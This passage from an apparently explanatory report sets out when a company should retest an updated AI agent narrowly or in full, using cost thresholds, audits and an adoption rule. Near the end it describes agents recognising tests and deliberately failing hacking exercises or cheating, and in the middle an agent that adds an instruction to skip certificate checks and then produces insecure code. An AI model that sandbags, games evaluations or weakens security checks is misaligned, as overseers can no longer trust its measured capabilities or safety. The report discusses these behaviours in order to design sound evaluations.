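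The loss figure should include only damage that the company could prevent by finding the problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows that testing a deployed agent does not reduce failures if the results cannot lead to a repair. If the company would keep the agent running unchanged whatever it found, neither retest is worth its cost.

### When many instances share the part

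Now suppose that 40 instances share the changed part and a missed problem costs 5,000 in each, for a total loss of 200,000. If retesting one instance also shows what would happen in the other 39, the extra cost is still 100. The wider test is then worth the extra cost when p is above about 0.17%, and even a p of 3% is 18 times that threshold.

Both assumptions need checking. Losses add up in this way only if the problem causes losses at every instance before anyone reacts. If the company fixed the part after losses at five instances, the total would be 25,000 and the break-even p would be 1.3%. The total could also exceed 200,000, for example if passwords stolen from one customer gave access to another's systems.

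A retest of one instance may also be weak evidence about the others, because safety findings often depend on the scaffold and memory. If the results didn't apply to the others at all, the company would have to run the wider test on all 40 instances. The extra cost would then be 4,000, and the break-even p would return to 6.7%. If 12 well-chosen instances could represent all 40, the extra cost would be 1,200 and the break-even p would be 2%.

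### Estimating how much each retest detects

Developers of ordinary software can measure how much a narrow test misses because they have results from running every test. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at T-Technologies, trained on past full runs, that picks 15% of the user-interface tests for each code change. These tests detect more than 95% of failures and take about a sixth of the time of a full run. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) reports that Facebook's selection program kept at least a 99% chance of picking a test that would have detected a fault.

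A company can't assume similar rates for an agent, because it is harder to tell which tests a change will affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimated overall scores from a subset of questions but did not measure how many regressions the subset would miss.

The scaffold's own software tests are no substitute for a retest. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent whose developers maintain more than 300 tests, none of which runs the agent on a representative set of coding tasks. Some releases passed all the tests but still made the agent less effective or more expensive to run.

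An agent's own predictions may be even less useful. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent repeatedly edited a scaffold and predicted which of 89 command-line tasks each edit would fix or break. Over nine rounds, it correctly predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the new failures, compared with 5.4% for random guesses. If the narrow retest in the example relied on such predictions and detected 11% of problems, the wider retest would be worth running once p exceeded 2.5%.

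The company can estimate its own detection rates by borrowing from mutation testing, in which developers insert small faults to see whether their tests detect them. It could give a copy of the agent a note to skip confirmations, or a prompt line that weakens refusals, and count how often each retest detects the problem. Small trials give only rough estimates, so if a narrow retest detects 12 of 20 planted problems, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 36% to 81%. Real problems may also be harder to detect than planted ones.

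### The procedure in order

1. Apply the mandatory triggers. If a law, a policy or the company's own rules require a full assessment, run it, and use the attribution only to decide where to look first.

2. Read the attribution. Use a separate one for each property that matters, and check that the same people or grading program scored both versions of the agent.

3. Check the interactions. Keep two parts together unless the interval for their interaction rules out an effect large enough to matter.

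4. Choose a provisional scope. Calculate the total expected cost of each option, as in the table above, and take the lowest. Include retests of other instances if they share the part.

5. Run the retest on the current system. Decide beforehand which results would widen it.

6. Widen the retest if any of those results appear.

The company should add its own trigger to the first step for any change to the process that creates or approves updates. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that such changes may invalidate earlier checks. They describe an experiment with an agent that could rewrite a second agent and its own method for improving that agent. Some practice tasks used untrusted security certificates, so the agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote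 insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

Zhang and Esposito's data show why the second step includes the graders. They used human ratings of 2,611 recordings to study an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, while the agent's estimated improvement over five months was 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores levelled off, which hid the improvement. If different people grade the April and November agents, an ablation can similarly attribute to one part a score difference that the graders caused.

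For the last step, the company could use rules like these:

| Result of the first retest | What to do next |
|---|---|
| One confirmed severe failure | Restrict the agent, retest the whole system, and retest other instances that share a suspect part |
| A failure that disappears when either of two parts returns to its old version | Retest the whole system |
| A change in a test that the updated part should not affect | Retest the whole system |
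| Different results in instances from the same group | Split the group and test more instances on each side |
| Too few runs to tell | Run more, and retest the whole system if the answer is still unclear by a fixed date |
| No change, with enough runs to have detected one | Keep the narrow scope and record the result |

The last two rows follow a distinction in *AgentAssay* (2026), which gives each comparison a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. A version fails if its success rate has fallen by a statistically significant amount that is also large enough to matter. It passes if the test finds no significant fall and had enough runs that it would probably have detected one. Suppose a fall in refusals from 90% to 80% would matter. With 40 independent requests per version, a test has about a one in three chance of detecting that fall, so finding no significant fall would be inconclusive.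 Raising that chance to 80% takes about 160 requests per version.

### When the attribution is missing or contradictory

If the company has no attribution at all, perhaps because nobody saved the April memory, it should by default retest the whole system for a dangerous capability or a safety property, using the instance where a failure would do the most damage. If the weights or a scaffold release changed, it should also test a sample of other instances. It should wait for the results before widening permissions or adding customers. For a property such as code style, a narrow test is a reasonable default.

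Attributions can also conflict. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, adding only the new memory raised success on 30 hard tasks from 51.7% to 63.3%, but the scaffold with all four new parts reached only 53.3%. On 55 medium tasks, the complete scaffold did better than any part alone. An evaluator could therefore give memory much of the credit based on one test, and infer from another that the other parts had cancelled out its benefit.

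When two attribution results disagree, the company should check whether they came from different tasks or comparison points. If that explains the disagreement, the company can use the result that matches the current system and the property in question. Otherwise, it should proceed as if it had no attribution. An average of the two results might not describe either one.

Running more of the same tests may not resolve an uncertain attribution. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks. They calculated a reliability score from 0 to 1, the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Depending on the benchmark, the score was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone.

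Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark covered only two or three scaffolds. These figures concern rankings of different models, so they may not apply directly to two versions of one agent. They still suggest that a company with a doubtful attribution should test the system's parts in more combinations before adding tasks, and that a result for the whole system is easier to trust than a result for a single part.

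### Checking the routing with random audits

The company can check its choices by also running the full retest on a random sample of the changes it tested narrowly. It can then record how often the full retest finds a problem that the narrow one missed.

After n independent audits without a miss, the 95% upper limit on this frequency is about 3/n, as before, or exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 60 audits, the limit is about 4.9% with no misses and about 7.7% with one.

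This frequency is the product of p and the extra share of problems detected, so the company can compare it directly with the extra cost divided by the loss. In the example, that threshold is 100 divided by 5,000, or 2%. A limit of 4.9% is above the threshold, so it doesn't show that narrow testing is better. Showing that would take 149 audits without a miss. If 40 instances share the part and their losses add up, the threshold falls to 0.05% and the company would need about 6,000 audits, so it can't use this method to justify narrow tests of widely shared parts.

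Collecting enough audits is also slow and expensive. At one update every two days, a company that audits a tenth of its updates would need more than three years to complete 60 audits, and one that audits half would need eight months. The 60 full retests would cost an extra 6,000 units, which is more than one missed problem costs. Auditing is therefore most useful to a company that makes many similar changes, although each audit may also catch a problem in time to fix it.

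A clean audit record means little if the full retest itself misses problems. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when researchers report no harm in a drug trial, readers should ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the full retest detects 90% of problems, the audits can't reveal the other 10%, so the company should also compare the results with later incidents. When an audit finds a problem that a narrow test missed, the company should recheck earlier changes that it sent to a narrow test for the same reason.

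### A rule for adopting updates

After the retest, the company has to decide whether to adopt the update. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule that limits the chance of adopting an update that brings no real gain. The rule applies to changes in the scaffold or memory of an agent whose weights stay fixed.

The rule uses a score from 0 to 1 for each task. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails. L is the improvement on those tasks, averaged over all tasks. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that the agent already handles. In the worst case, all of that change is harmful, so:

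overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

Suppose the agent fails 40% of tasks and an update lets it solve half of them, so L is 0.20. If scores on the other 60% change by 0.10 on average, the loss there is at most 0.06. The overall gain is then at least 0.14.

The company has only estimates of these quantities. The rule, called Two-Gate, therefore sets a minimum τ for the estimate of L and a maximum δ for the estimate of D. It also requires a positive safety margin:

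τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z) × (δ + ε_D) > 0

Each ε is the possible error in one estimate. With τ at 0.20, δ at 0.10 and errors of 0.04 for L, 0.01 for Z and 0.05 for D, the margin is about 0.07, so the company can adopt the update. If every error doubled, the margin would be slightly negative and the company would have to reject the update.

Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of adopting an update whose true gain is smaller than this margin is at most β, where β limits the chance that the error allowances are too small. This guarantee applies to each proposed update, so it doesn't limit the share of adopted updates that are mistakes. If β is 1% and only two of 288 proposed updates pass, both could be mistakes and the guarantee would still hold.

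The proof depends on several conditions:

- The model's weights, the scoring method and the mix of user tasks stay the same.
- The company tests each update on tasks that played no part in creating it.
- After adopting an update, the company collects new reference data from the updated agent.

The theory doesn't cover weight updates. It also doesn't cover a scaffold change that seems harmless but leads customers to use the agent for different work, unless the company corrects for that shift.

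The rule also gives little protection to rare kinds of tasks. If the average change on tasks the agent already handles is 0.10, a group that makes up a tenth of them could go from complete success to complete failure. Dangerous requests are probably a much smaller group. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the average change in the worst-affected share of tasks, such as 5%, which protects every group at least that large. It can need up to about 20 times as much test data.

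A company could instead apply the rule to refusals alone, but this fails when the refusal rate is already high. For example, if the agent refuses 95% of dangerous requests, the largest possible gain is 0.05. With δ at 0.10, the rule has to allow for a loss of 0.095, so no update could pass. Cai and colleagues offer an alternative that subtracts the measured losses instead of the largest allowed change.

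They also tried a related rule on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Of 288 proposed scaffold changes, 95 appeared to meet the target in a separate audit. Only two of the 288 had passed the original validation on 48 tasks, and both were among the 95. The rule had rejected one useful change with an estimated improvement of 0.146 because the true improvement could have been as low as 0.038, below the required 0.05. Many of the 95 may have met the target by chance, but the trial suggests that strict rules reject good updates when tests are small.

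Two-Gate is therefore better at preventing losses of ordinary performance than at detecting danger. An agent that becomes much better at hacking could pass easily, because the new skill may raise its score.

### If the loss figure is a guess

Nobody knows how large a loss a missed problem would cause, so basing the calculation on a single estimate gives a guess false precision. The company can instead work out how large the loss would have to be to change the decision. In the example, the wider test is worth running when the loss exceeds about 11,100 units if p is 3%, or about 2,800 if p is 12%. People who disagree about whether the loss is 20,000 or 200,000 can still agree to run the wider test.

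If plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the company should choose the wider test, since testing too little can cost far more than an unnecessary retest. For outcomes the company would never accept, requiring a full retest is better than inventing a loss figure.

### If the capability is new

A more serious objection is that the company can't estimate p for a capability that no earlier agent had. Past audits show how often familiar changes caused familiar problems, but they may be of little use for judging the first update that lets an agent carry out a complete attack on its own.

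With 40 instances and a break-even level of 0.17%, the company will rarely have enough evidence that p is below that level. Signs of a new capability should therefore trigger the wider test without an estimate of p.

Full retests at fixed intervals add protection, because they take place even if every estimate of p was wrong. T-Technologies does something similar for ordinary software by running the accumulated tests each night. Zhang and Esposito give a formula for the interval. If a full retest costs c and takes place every h weeks, and the expected weekly loss grows by r for each week since the last retest, the average weekly cost is:

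c/h + r × h/2

The average cost is lowest when h = √(2c/r). With c at 120 units and r at 2.4, the best interval is ten weeks, and the average cost is 24 units a week. An interval of five or 20 weeks would cost 30. Because of the square root, bad guesses raise the average cost fairly little. A company that underestimated r by a factor of four would choose 20 weeks, and its average cost would be 25% above the minimum.

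This simple version assumes that the test is precise and that the agent's reliability drifts gradually. In Zhang and Esposito's data, a test result stopped being useful after about five weeks, but that estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden changes. A dangerous capability may also appear suddenly, so the company should treat the calculated interval as a maximum.

Retesting at fixed intervals also helps catch changes that no update record shows. The interviewing agent's reliability shifted during periods with no recorded software release, possibly because the vendor changed a model without renaming it or because the agent was interviewing different people.

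### If the agent recognises the test

Attribution also depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each family of closed models, the newest model did best. The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one during a task or act differently as a result.

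If an agent recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, ablation can attribute capability to the wrong part. Suppose the April weights solve 12 of 40 hacking exercises. The new weights could solve 20, but they also lead the agent to recognise the exercises and deliberately fail eight. Both versions then score 12, and the new weights appear to add nothing. Notes from earlier tests could have the same effect by helping the agent recognise the exercises. If the agent instead uses its knowledge of the test to cheat, the weights or notes can appear to add more capability than they do.

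A wider retest may not help, because the agent can recognise that it is a test too. If recognition halved both detection rates in the example, to 30% and 45%, the break-even p would rise from 6.7% to 13.3%. The company might then do better to spend the money on more realistic tests.

Li and colleagues have released their method as a tool that works with any test compatible with Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models. The company could use it on each saved version of the agent to check whether new weights or notes have made the exercises easier to recognise as tests. It should not rely on the agent to say that it is in a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that a model's internal activity can differ between tests and real use even when its text gives little sign of the difference.

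*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory to examine safety arguments that rest on tests. The company can apply a simple version of this by asking whether its reasons for a narrow retest would still hold if the agent were trying to look safe. A low score on the hacking exercises would no longer justify a narrow retest, because an agent can fail on purpose. Eight newly solved exercises would still be a reason to widen the retest if a check finds no cheating, because an agent can't solve them without the skill.
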